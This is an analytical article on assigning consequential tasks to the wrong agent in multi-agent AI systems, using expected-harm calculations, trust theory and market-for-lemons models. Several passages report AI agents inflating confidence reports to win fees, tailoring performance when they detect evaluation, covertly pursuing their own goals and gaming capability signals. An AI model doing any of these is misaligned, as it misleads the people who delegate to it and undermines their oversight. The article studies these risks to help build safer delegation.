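# Giving high-stakes tasks to weak or untrustworthy agents in multi-agent systems

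## What it means to give a consequential task to the wrong agent

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, which may be programs, robots or people, that divide a larger job among themselves. Someone or something, called the allocator here, has to decide which agent does which part. Misallocation is an assignment of tasks that carries more expected harm than another available assignment. It matters most for consequential tasks, whose failure would cause large or irreversible harm compared with the rest of the work. Misallocation can happen without any attack or fraud, for example when an honest allocator gives the riskiest job to an honest agent that is bad at it.

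Researchers have no settled name for this failure. *EAIR* (2026), a study of how AI agents in company systems fail together, uses the term "capability misrouting" and tests for it with a contract review. The contract contains three defects, each harder to spot than the last. The decisive one is a clause on where data may be stored, which violates an internal policy. Only the legal agent has the knowledge base needed to detect the violation, so a generalist agent could read the contract carefully and still miss it. Whether an agent is the wrong choice therefore depends on the task, and a general ranking of agents will not always show which ones are unsuitable.

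### How agents get their tasks

Most recent work on the problem concerns LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text. It becomes an agent when it can use tools, such as a web search or a file editor, repeatedly, choosing each step based on the last result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a common arrangement, used in the AI company's own product. A lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the work and assigns pieces of it to sub-agents, which search in parallel and report back. One test asked for the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator split the job among sub-agents and the system found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step failed.

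Sub-agents are often less capable than the agent above them, but there is usually a good reason to use them. *History Matters* (2026) models a chain in which agent A can delegate to B and B to C. Each agent is more capable than the next, but the lower agent does simple tasks at lower cost, so the agent above it has an incentive to delegate them. The model assumes that every agent knows the abilities and costs of all the others. In practice, whoever assigns the tasks seldom knows this, and failure at a simple task can still do great damage.

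The allocator is whoever assigns the task, and the delegate is the agent that receives it. In a centralised system, the orchestrator chooses the delegate, sometimes from a registry that lists each agent's skills, past record and availability. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, doubt that registries will scale to a web full of agents and argue for markets in which agents bid. Under the Contract Net Protocol, introduced in 1980, an agent announces a task, others submit bids based on their capabilities, and the announcer picks the bidder that seems most suitable. Agents can also choose tasks for themselves. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes teams whose members claim tasks from a shared queue.

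A central allocator has to know its agents, while a market depends on what bidders say they can do. A bare queue doesn't compare agents at all, so the consequential task goes to whichever worker is free.

Many handoffs fail for reasons unrelated to the choice of delegate. The office workflows in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) broke down when an agent never passed the task on, or passed it on without information the next agent needed. In one run, an agent handed over a software test before creating the branch of code to test, and did not retry afterwards. Anthropic had similar trouble with vague instructions. When sub-agents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Better instructions would have helped in all these cases, but a different delegate might not have.

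Giving a task to the wrong system is riskier with agents than with a chatbot. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents act directly on other systems, so people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. The report cautions that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed multi-agent systems is still limited.

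### Competence and integrity

An agent may be wrong for a task because it lacks the skill, or because nobody can count on it to use its skill as asked. The standard account of this distinction comes from *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), in which Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) treated trust as a mental state of the delegator. They called trust a bet because it always carries some risk, and proposed a "degree of trust" as the basis for deciding rationally whether to delegate.

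Two years later they took the idea apart in more detail. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as "the mental counter-part of delegation" and list the beliefs that make it up. The delegator has to believe that the other agent is able to do the task (competence) and that it will actually do it (disposition). Where the other agent has intentions of its own, disposition comes down to whether it intends to do the task and whether it will persist. Circumstances also have to give it the opportunity. The degree of trust is a product:

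degree of trust = opportunity × ability × (intention × persistence)

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible the delegator finds the corresponding belief, and the formula assumes the factors are independent.

Suppose that opportunity is certain, and that an allocator rates one agent at 0.95 for ability and 0.70 for willingness (intention times persistence), and another at 0.70 for ability and 0.95 for willingness. Multiplying ability by willingness gives 0.665 for both, so an allocator that looked only at the product would treat them as interchangeable. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to this. Training might improve the less able agent but would not help the less willing one, whose motives or supervision would have to change.

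A weak agent has low reliability on the task in question, whatever its intentions. An untrustworthy agent may be able to do the task but cannot be relied on to do it as asked. This account does not require a language model to have intentions, because only the one who trusts needs beliefs and goals. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, apply the concept to instruments and technologies as well as to people. The allocator needs to predict whether the delegate will act as requested.

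It can be hard to tell which defect caused a failure. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although a system trained on an imperfect objective may exploit its loopholes. They also consider work passed between AI agents too opaque for an observer to separate incompetence from malice. The cause makes no difference to the expected harm from a single assignment, because a 30% chance of failure is equally bad whether the agent is clumsy or shirking. But it does affect how far past results can be extrapolated. Tomašev and colleagues mention experiments in which models recognised they were being evaluated, and others in which models tailored their performance to the evaluation. A clean test record from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will work unsupervised than the same record from an agent that is merely weak.

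### Expected harm and excess harm

Reliability, in what follows, is the probability that a delegate completes a given kind of task correctly, and stakes are the size of the harm if the task fails. The expected harm of an assignment is the sum over all tasks:

expected harm = Σ (stakes of the task × probability that its delegate fails at it)

The excess harm of an assignment is its expected harm minus the expected harm of the best available assignment. An assignment is a misallocation if its excess harm is above zero.

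In a simple example, three tasks have stakes of 100, 10 and 1, in any unit, and three agents fail 2%, 10% and 30% of the time. Each agent takes one task, so there are six possible assignments.

| Failure rate of the agent on the task with stakes 100 | On the task with stakes 10 | On the task with stakes 1 | Expected harm | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 30% | 3.30 | 0 |
| 2% | 30% | 10% | 5.10 | 1.80 |
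| 10% | 2% | 30% | 10.50 | 7.20 |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 13.02 | 9.72 |
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 30.30 | 27.00 |
| 30% | 10% | 2% | 31.02 | 27.72 |

The best assignment has an expected harm of 3.3 (2 + 1 + 0.3) and the worst 31.02 (30 + 1 + 0.02), more than nine times as much. Assigning the tasks at random would give 15.54 on average. Every row has the same average failure rate, 14%, and the same expected number of failures, 0.42, so a manager who tracked only the share of tasks that failed could not tell the assignments apart.

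The pattern arises because, when two agents swap tasks, the expected harm changes by the difference in stakes times the difference in failure rates. Swapping the best and worst agents between the largest and smallest tasks changes it by 99 × 0.28, or 27.72, which is the whole gap between the top and bottom rows. Swaps between tasks of similar stakes, or between agents of similar reliability, make little difference. If the 2% agent gets the largest task, the total is at most 5.1, however the other two tasks are assigned.

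The example gives each agent a single failure rate for all tasks. Real agents' failure rates vary by task, as with the legal and generalist agents in the contract review, so the allocator needs a separate rate for each pairing of agent and task.

Whether an agent is the wrong choice depends largely on which alternatives count as available. Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an AI agent with a task: do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, pass it to another agent that has earned its trust, or try an agent it has never worked with. Two more options are to give the task to a person or leave it undone. Suppose a person who would fail at the largest task only 1% of the time is free to take it. The 2% agent then moves to the task worth 10 and the 10% agent to the task worth 1, and the expected harm falls to 1.3. The assignment in the top row of the table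 now has an excess harm of 2.

People cost money and take time, though, and leaving work undone can also do harm. A fair comparison has to count all of this for each option, in the same unit as the stakes. Otherwise the formula would assign every task, however trivial, to whoever is most careful. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) treats this tension as a trade-off between the share of delegation decisions that are unsafe and the loss from work that stays unfinished or turns out badly. An operator would never let sub-agents act on their own if unsafe decisions were the only concern, and would delegate everything if finishing the work were all that mattered. How much to delegate between these extremes depends on the severity of the task, the reliability of the sub-agents and the operator's tolerance for risk.

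Expected harm also doesn't capture how likely the largest losses are. If the three agents fail independently, the chance that all three tasks fail is 0.06%. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together. In the extreme case, where the more reliable agents fail only when the less reliable ones do too, the chance of losing all three tasks rises to 2%, while the expected harm stays at 3.3. That difference would matter to an allocator that could not survive losing all three at once. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for a related concern with a threshold of acceptable damage. Some losses may be too large to risk, however improbable they are and however good the payoff, so an allocator with such a threshold will sometimes refuse the assignment with the lowest expected harm.

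### Three standards for a wrong assignment

The calculation above assumes that the failure rates are known. An allocator usually has to estimate them, and when the estimates differ from the true rates, "wrong agent" can mean several things.

One can judge an assignment by the agents' true reliability. The assignment is then wrong if another available assignment had lower expected harm, whatever anyone believed. This is the strictest sense of misallocation, because it depends on the harm that people can expect to suffer. By this standard, an allocator may be at fault even if they had no way of knowing better.

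One can also judge an assignment by the evidence the allocator had, so that it is wrong only if a reasonable reading of that evidence favoured a different assignment. But the evidence may be very poor. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) notes that current protocols for delegation between agents rely on quality scores that the agents report about themselves, and that a rational agent has an incentive to inflate its score to attract work. An allocator that picks the top scorer is in a sense following the evidence, but it has not checked where the scores came from. Judging allocators only by the evidence they had also rewards them for gathering little of it.

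The remaining standard covers evidence the allocator could have obtained with little time or money. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that the delegator knows enough when getting one more piece of evidence would take more time and money than the evidence is worth to the decision. In their account, over-confidence leads to "delegating to an unreliable or incompetent trustee", while too much diffidence leads to endless checks and passing over good partners.

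The three-task example shows how the value of checking depends on the stakes. Suppose an allocator has to fill the tasks with stakes of 100 and 1, and knows that one of two agents fails 2% of the time and the other 30%, but not which is which. Assigning them by coin toss gives an expected harm of 16.16, while assigning the better agent to the larger task gives 2.3. A test that identified the better agent would therefore prevent up to 13.86 units of expected harm, and skipping it would be a clear mistake if the burden of running it were equivalent to 1 unit. With stakes of 2 and 1, the same test would prevent only 0.14 units, so tossing a coin would be better.

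This last standard seems the most useful for judging an allocator, since it excuses honest ignorance but not a convenient failure to find out. The agent's true reliability is still the right standard for assessing the damage itself. Legal fault for choosing the delegate is a separate question with its own rules.

### Four hard cases

If the agent with a 2% failure rate gets the task with stakes of 100 and fails, the assignment was still right on all three standards. A bad assignment that happens to succeed is more dangerous in practice. In the worst row of the table, the largest task still succeeds 70% of the time, so a bad allocator can go several rounds without an incident and mistake this for proof of good judgment.

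A failure can still be a reason to choose differently next time. Suppose the allocator was 95% sure that its delegate fails 2% of the time, and thought there was a 5% chance that it fails 30% of the time. Its estimate of the risk was then 3.4%, well below the 10% risk of using the other agent. After a single failure, updating by Bayes' rule lowers the 95% to about 56% and raises the estimated risk to about 14%. The agent with the 10% failure rate is now the better choice for the next task of this kind, even though choosing the first agent was correct before the failure.

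Suppose the pool contains only three weak agents, which fail 30%, 35% and 40% of the time. Their best arrangement has an expected harm of 33.9, which is worse than the worst arrangement of the original three, but its excess harm is zero. If these agents are the only option, the allocator has done nothing wrong, and any fault lies with whoever assembled the pool.

Usually the allocator does not have to give every task to the pool. Suppose leaving the largest task undone would cause a harm of 20. The allocator could then drop it and give the other two to the better agents, for an expected harm of 23.35, so handing out all three tasks has an excess harm of 10.55 after all. An orchestrator that can only pick an agent from its list cannot choose this option. The delegates may not suggest it either. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents trained to follow instructions and to please will be reluctant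 to reject a request, even one beyond their ability.

A new agent joins with no track record. Its true failure rate is 1%, but the allocator knows only that newcomers fail 20% of the time on average. The newcomer should get the largest task if agents are judged by their true reliability, and every round in which the agent with a 2% failure rate keeps that task is a small misallocation. But the allocator is right to refuse the newcomer given the available evidence, because the expected harm would be ten times as large. The two verdicts conflict, but each is correct by its own standard.

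Low-stakes trials can expose a poor newcomer quickly and with little harm. An agent that fails 20% of the time would get through twenty trials without an error only about 1% of the time, and each trial on a task with stakes of 1 has an expected harm of 0.2. Confirming that a newcomer is excellent takes much longer. The allocator needs 149 trials without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. Reputation scores based on other allocators' experience can shorten the wait. But even a long record on easy tasks may not show how the newcomer would do on a consequential one.

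An allocator can know its agents perfectly and still give a consequential task to the wrong one because it misjudges the stakes. If it mixes up the task with stakes of 100 and the task with stakes of 1, it correctly applies the recommended rule to the swapped stakes and calculates an expected harm of 3.3, but the actual expected harm is 31.02.

This mistake is easy to make because tasks with very different stakes can look alike. Tomašev and colleagues classify drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending an email to an outsider or deleting the database as irreversible. The agent that judges the stakes may also be far from the consequences. In a security system that Anthropic uses as an example, a triage agent grades every alert by severity and type before a specialist sees it. Anthropic warns that when a router misclassifies an event, the system "fails silently",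 with no crash to reveal the error.

The three standards therefore have to cover the task as well as the agent. An allocator can be wrong about the stakes, careless with the evidence it had about them, or negligent in not seeking more. Checking whether an action can be undone takes little effort and would catch many of the worst mistakes about stakes, so ignorance of the stakes will often be harder to excuse than ignorance about a delegate.

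## How misallocation differs from exploitation

No agent lied or cheated in the three-task example, yet the expected harm depended heavily on which agent got which task. In exploitation, by contrast, an agent deliberately gains at another's expense through deception, attack or abuse of its position. The argument for treating misallocation as a separate failure has three premises:

- An assignment can lead to serious harm even though no agent gains by deceit or attack.
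- Making every agent honest would not remove this harm.
- Giving the tasks to different agents, without changing any of the agents, would remove it.

If these hold, misallocation needs its own remedy, because an operator could remove every dishonest agent and still suffer the harm. But all three need some qualification, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Harm without deceit

The contract review in *EAIR* gives the most direct evidence that misallocation can happen without an attack. An orchestrator chose among a legal, a commercial and a generalist reviewer based on what each reported about its own capabilities. In 149 of 240 runs (62%), it passed over the legal reviewer, the only one equipped for the job. All ten language models in the study made this mistake, at rates from 17% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 92% (Mistral Large 3).

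EAIR lists this failure separately from "capability-signaling gaming", in which agents claim increasing ability over repeated rounds and win more of the work without performing better. A single overconfident bid counts as misrouting. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers in the 149 runs bid honestly. A reviewer may overstate its ability by mistake or to win the job, and the bid looks the same either way.

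The runs are also better evidence of how often misrouting happens than of how much harm it does, because later steps in the simulated workflow usually stopped the error. The full chain of failures reached final approval in only 6 of the 240 runs. The case for serious harm depends instead on the task, since a clause that breaches the data storage policy does the same damage whether the reviewer concealed it or could not recognise it.

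### Why honesty is not enough

An honest agent reports what it believes about itself, but that belief may be wrong. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) gave a language model multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked how confident it was, with no incentive to exaggerate. Its average confidence was 82%, but it got only 73% of the answers right. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

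An allocator that believed such a claim would expect the model to fail at most 10% of the time. It would therefore choose the model over a delegate known to fail 12% of the time, even though the model actually fails 13% of the time. The difference is small, but the allocator can make this mistake without anyone lying. An honest agent that gives fluent wrong answers can mislead an allocator in the same way.

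Honest agents also can't correct the allocator's own mistakes. The allocator that mixed up the stakes of the largest and smallest tasks had every agent's exact failure rate. A shared queue never compares the agents, so honest claims about their ability wouldn't change who gets a task.

Honest reporting would be enough to prevent misallocation if agents knew their own failure rates and the allocator knew the stakes and used the reports properly. Misallocation among honest agents therefore depends on agents knowing their failure rates imperfectly or on allocators making mistakes. Both assumptions seem safe.

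### What reassignment can fix

Reassignment removes excess harm by definition, but how much of a system's total harm is excess is an empirical question. The share was 89% in the worst assignment of the three-task example, and zero in the best arrangement of the three weak agents when they had to take every task.

In an experiment in EAIR, an AI agent repaired the contract workflow by changing its controls, while the models, the list of reviewers, the task and the scoring rules stayed the same. In all 20 new runs, the workflow escalated the defective contract instead of signing it.

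This is encouraging but weak evidence. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and the retest used one model, while the original figure of 62% came from ten. In addition, the point of control that EAIR names for this workflow is evidence of a substantive review before approval. Requiring this evidence can prevent harm from a bad choice of reviewer without improving the choice. The retest therefore shows that the same agents can be safer under different rules, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reassigning the task.

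### The objection that this is ordinary unreliability

A sceptic could say that whenever a weak agent fails at an important task, the only problem is that the agent is weak. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a framework that would support this view. It studies people, called principals, who each delegate their decisions to a machine agent. In one example, two passengers ride in separate self-driving cars, each of which can take a motorway or a seafront road. Control fails if a car takes a road its passenger dislikes, and cooperation fails if both cars take the same road and cause congestion. Either failure can come from poor alignment, where the players want different things, or from a lack of capability. In this framework, a weak agent's poor performance on an important task would be a failure of control caused by a lack of capability.

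But each principal in this model has one fixed agent, so the model can't represent a bad choice between agents. Capability in the model is a property of the individual agent, whereas misallocation depends on how agents are matched to tasks.

If all three agents in the three-task example failed at every task 14% of the time, they would be just as unreliable on average as before. But every assignment would have an expected harm of 15.54, so none would be a misallocation, because the agents would no longer differ in reliability.

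Making agents more reliable can increase excess harm. Suppose the best agent improves from a 2% failure rate to 0%, but the allocator keeps it on the smallest task and leaves the 30% agent on the largest. Expected harm barely falls, from 31.02 to 31. Under the best available assignment, it would fall much more, from 3.3 to 1.3, so excess harm rises from 27.72 to 29.7.

Perfect agents would end misallocation. Until then, the reliability of agents and the assignment of tasks are separate problems, and changing which agent gets which task may be much easier than making the agents more reliable.

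### The objection that this is only inefficiency

Matching workers to jobs is an old problem in economics, and getting it wrong usually just wastes time and money. The same is true for most tasks given to AI agents, but misallocation is more serious when failure does irreversible harm or hurts people outside the system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents already do work ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. Choosing the wrong agent to advise a commander can do this more serious kind of harm.

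A bad assignment can also look efficient. The reviewers in the contract workflow advertised how quickly they could finish, so an orchestrator under time pressure might get a review sooner by choosing the wrong one. Removing time pressure did more than any other change in the study to reduce misrouting and improve detection of the decisive defect. A workflow can complete its task and still break a rule, so EAIR records the two outcomes separately.

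An inefficient outcome can still be harmful. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Economists call such outcomes inefficient, and Hammond and colleagues include warfare among their examples.

### The choice and the act

The distinction between misallocation and exploitation is hardest to defend when the delegate is capable but untrustworthy. If an allocator gives such a delegate access to a bank account and the delegate takes the money, the harm looks like plain exploitation.

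However, that loss resulted from both the allocator's decision to expose the account and the delegate's decision to take the money. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a sequence of decisions that covers allocating the task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. The allocator's decisions can be wrong even if the delegate never abuses its position.

Suppose a task has stakes of 100. Agent A can be relied on to try its best but fails 20% of the time, so its expected harm is 20. Agent B misuses the task with probability q and otherwise fails only 2% of the time:

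expected harm of choosing B = q × harm from misuse + (1 − q) × 2

If misuse does the same 100 units of harm as an ordinary failure, B is better as long as q is below 18.4%. But a capable agent that abuses its access may do far more damage than a clumsy one. If misuse does 1,000 units of harm, B is better only when q is below 1.8%.

Now let q be 10%. If misuse does 100 units of harm, B has an expected harm of 11.8 and the allocator is right to choose it. If B then misuses the task, that is exploitation without misallocation. If misuse does 1,000 units of harm, B has an expected harm of 101.8, and choosing it is a misallocation even though B has a 90% chance of not misusing the task. If B does misuse it, both misallocation and exploitation have occurred. Punishing or deterring B addresses the exploitation, and picking A or giving B less access addresses the misallocation.

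The objection has more force when a delegate lies to get the task, because an honest delegate would have prevented the bad choice. The assignment is still wrong given the delegate's true reliability, but the allocator may be blameless given the evidence it had, unless an easy check would have exposed the lie. Exploitation and misallocation can therefore overlap, and exploitation can cause misallocation.

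### When a less aligned delegate is the better choice

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for a principal who is unsure about both an agent's values and its capability. It considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values align with the principal's, and its reach, meaning the range of options and problems open to it.

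Few real agents would meet the conditions for a principal to be willing to hand them any decision whatsoever. Even if the principal and agent share the same values, the principal needs what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. This means that if she learns the agent expects a quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, she must also come to share the agent's preferences between possible acts once she learns what it believes and wants.

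The conditions are much weaker for a limited set of problems. Herrmann and colleagues model each problem as a gamble to accept or reject. The loss is the expected size of the mistakes, which are accepting gambles that turn out badly and rejecting ones that would have turned out well. The gain is the expected payoff from accepting gambles that turn out well:

score = loss − gain

Lower scores are better. The principal should delegate if the agent's score on the problems it would face is no higher than hers on the problems she would face. Among several candidates, she should choose the one with the lowest score.

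In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box whenever its expected payoff is not negative. Alice can reach three boxes. Bob can reach those three and two more, which contain only positive payoffs. Alice's score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57, where lower is better, so she should delegate to him although his judgment is no better than hers. If Bob charged her a fee, his interests would conflict with hers, but she would still gain by delegating if the fee was below 1.46. Even an agent that tried to minimise her payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better than her best one.

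Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that reach can also make things much worse. For example, when Agent B could do ten times as much damage, the highest acceptable chance of misuse fell from 18.4% to 1.8%. An agent's wider reach may therefore be a reason not to choose it for consequential tasks.

The analysis assumes that both sides maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this is rarely true in practice. The score is also an average, and it includes no threshold above which a loss is too large to risk.

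### What inflated confidence costs the user

Misallocation is hardest to separate from exploitation when the allocator relies on the delegate's own report. Arghal and colleagues study this situation for people delegating to AI agents, not for agents delegating to each other. They model the person as a mathematical rule and did not test human users.

The model has two periods. In each, a user either does a task herself, which takes effort e and always works, or pays a smaller fee c to an agent that may fail. Success is worth r. Delegating is better when the agent's chance of success is above

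1 − (e − c) / r

For example, with a success worth 10, effort of 4 and a fee of 1, the agent needs a chance of success above 70%. The agent knows whether its chance on the current task is high or low, and it reports one or the other to the user. Honest agents tell the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees over the two periods. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

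Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour). If the user believed that all reports were true, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, and the agent could bluff without penalty. Only the risk of losing the next fee deters a strategic agent from bluffing. An agent that cares mainly about the current fee therefore bluffs on every hard task, as does a patient agent whose reputation would survive a failure.

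Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that misjudging its own ability couldn't explain any overconfidence. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would accept a confident report.

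The same incentives doubled the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the mathematics questions, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the model's behaviour in the two-period game would harm the user. She would be better off with an honest agent than doing everything herself, but she would lose 68% of that benefit if she believed the model's reports. They attribute 71% of the loss to destroyed information. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent distorts its reports could not recover this part, because she could no longer judge well enough from a confident report whether the agent will succeed. They call the remaining 29% exploitation,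 which a user with that knowledge could avoid.

"Exploitation" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The usual sense would cover the whole loss, because all of it begins with an agent that misreports to earn fees. Agents in the model also know their own chances exactly, so honesty would remove the entire loss, and the split is not evidence of misallocation among honest agents. It does show that seeing through a deception may not be enough to correct the assignment. The well-informed user makes the best decision her evidence allows, but she will still delegate some tasks she should have kept and keep others she should have delegated. To do better, she needs evidence about the agent from another source.

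### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market.

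Misallocation comes closest to miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with simulated driving. They trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each rule was workable, but the two conflicted. A common rule would have helped, but swapping the drivers would not have. With misallocation, reassigning the agents may help where a common rule would not, because a team can agree completely on who does what and carry out the plan smoothly even when the plan gives the most dangerous job to its weakest member.

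Misallocation is harder to distinguish from miscoordination when agents choose their own tasks. Hammond and colleagues say that agents with a common goal are miscoordinating to the extent that they fall short of the best result. By that definition, a team whose weakest member claims the most dangerous job from a shared queue is both miscoordinating and misallocating. If an orchestrator assigns that member the job instead, the delegates have no decision about who does what to coordinate.

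Conflict and collusion can lead to misallocation, for instance if two agents recommend each other for work that neither does well, but misallocation can also happen without them. Hammond and colleagues recognise that some risks come from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities" rather than their objectives, and discuss these under risk factors such as information asymmetries. Misallocation among honest agents fits best there, although the fault lies in the match between agent and task rather than in any one agent.

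They also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. The same may not be true of misallocation. More capable orchestrators may assign tasks better, but improving only the delegates can widen the gap between the assignment a system uses and the best one available.

### Principals and agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) takes its framework from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates work to an agent that wants something different and knows things the principal doesn't. The agent may hide what it is like before it gets the job (adverse selection), as a seller might hide a used car's defects, or hide what it does afterwards (moral hazard). The agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended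 and what happens.

This describes an untrustworthy delegate well, but a weak and honest one less well. Sub-agents see documents and take steps that the orchestrator cannot easily inspect, and Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models covertly pursued goals of their own. They hold that hidden information is "not problematic" by itself when agents report truthfully and their incentives are fully aligned. But an agent that doesn't know its own limits misinforms the allocator even when it reports truthfully. The model that answered mathematics questions, for example, was overconfident before it had anything to gain.

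The remedies also differ. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for a good find gives him one and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433, because the chance of a good find depends on his effort. If the miner were already working as hard as he could but was bad at finding gold, a bonus would achieve nothing, and the owner would need a different miner.

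Some of the economists' tools still help when agents are honest. Testing candidates before assigning the task exposes incompetence as well as lies. Tools that rely on agents knowing their own quality are less dependable. For example, the seller of a good used car can show that it is good by offering a warranty that the seller of a bad car couldn't afford. But an honest agent that overrates itself would offer the warranty too, and compensation after a failure helps little if the harm is irreversible.

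## Why capability claims, labels and self-selection send tasks to the wrong agent

An allocator that has never worked with an agent must rely on what the agent, or whoever runs it, says it can do. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that the protocols agents use to find and call each other leave out the most important information. In Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024, a server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs and outputs. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, agents publish a card that lists their skills. As of June 2026, neither protocol had a field for how often a skill succeeds, which inputs it often fails on, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires.

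Such a card explains how to call an agent but omits its failure rate, so an allocator can't use it to calculate expected harm. In Mittal's example, a planning agent needs a summary of a contract's indemnification clauses, which set out who covers whose losses. It finds an agent that advertises this skill but runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose and often confuses the parties. The agent returns a neat but wrong summary, and the planner copies it into the final document without any error message appearing.

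### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof analysed a similar problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose title uses American slang for bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case, only the worst cars remain for sale.

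Mittal applies this reasoning to an open network of agents. Reliable agents succeed with probability r_H and unreliable ones with a lower probability, r_L. Every agent knows which kind it is, but allocators see only the agents' advertisements, which cost nothing to publish. Agents earn more, through extra work or higher fees, when allocators believe they are more reliable.

Suppose one kind of advertisement earned more trust than the others. Unreliable agents could copy it for free, and it would lose its value as evidence. No claim can therefore separate the two kinds of agent, and an allocator has to treat them all as average:

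perceived reliability = λ × r_H + (1 − λ) × r_L

In Mittal's simulation, reliable agents succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. If half the agents are reliable but the allocator can't tell which, it expects any of them to succeed 73.5% of the time. On a task with stakes of 100, choosing one at random has an expected harm of 26.5, compared with 8 for a reliable agent. The excess harm is 18.5, even though the allocator has made the best possible use of its evidence.

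The pool of agents then gets worse. An agent has to spend money on computing, testing and careful design to become reliable, but it earns no more than one that doesn't. In the model, no agent spends the money, and the share of reliable agents falls to zero.

Reliable agents may also leave the market. Suppose earnings equal perceived reliability and reliable agents could earn 0.80 elsewhere. They will leave a market that pays 0.735, and the remaining agents succeed only 55% of the time. They would stay if at least 68% of the agents were reliable, because the average would then be at least 0.80. With many grades of quality instead of two, each departure lowers the average and can prompt the next.

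Once only unreliable agents are left, the expected harm of the same task is 45, but the excess harm is zero, as it was for the pool of three weak agents. An operator who tracked only excess harm, which measures how well the allocator chose among the available agents, would see an improvement while the actual harm rose.

Reliable agents can set themselves apart if allocators ask for a credential that is cheaper for them to earn than for unreliable agents, such as a pass in a real test. Mittal proves that the two kinds separate when

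cost to a reliable agent ≤ gain from a high rating < cost to an unreliable agent

In the simulation, an agent's payoff is 0.37 higher when allocators think it reliable than when they don't. A test that reduced reliable agents' payoffs by 0.05 and unreliable agents' by 0.40 would work. An unreliable agent would lose 0.03 overall by passing itself off as reliable, while a reliable agent would end up with 0.87 instead of 0.55. If the test doesn't reduce reliable agents' payoffs, it works as long as sustaining a false claim loses an agent more than it gains.

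In one simulation, half the agents start out reliable. When allocators accept agents' claims without checking them, the success rate drops to 55% within a few rounds. If the penalty for a false claim is 1.5 times the gain from making it, the success rate stays near 92%, and about 58% of agents pay to be reliable.

These results only illustrate the proofs, as Mittal acknowledges. The simulation doesn't query a language model, its success rates are assumptions, and the paper contains no measurements of a live network. The argument about withdrawal also fits less well when a company uses its own agents, since they can't leave for a better market, although their developers may see little point in improving them if nobody measures the results. Telling good agents from bad ones is a problem both within a company and in an open market.

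### Agents that are wrong with confidence

Mittal calls the fault in the indemnification example "confident-wrong", meaning that an agent returns a fluent, well-formed but false answer with no sign of doubt. A crash or timeout alerts the allocator, and a refusal is honest and useful, but a confident wrong answer goes unnoticed until someone checks it. An agent's reliability can also drift, because a provider may replace the model behind it without changing the advertisement, and the agent's past results then come from a different system.

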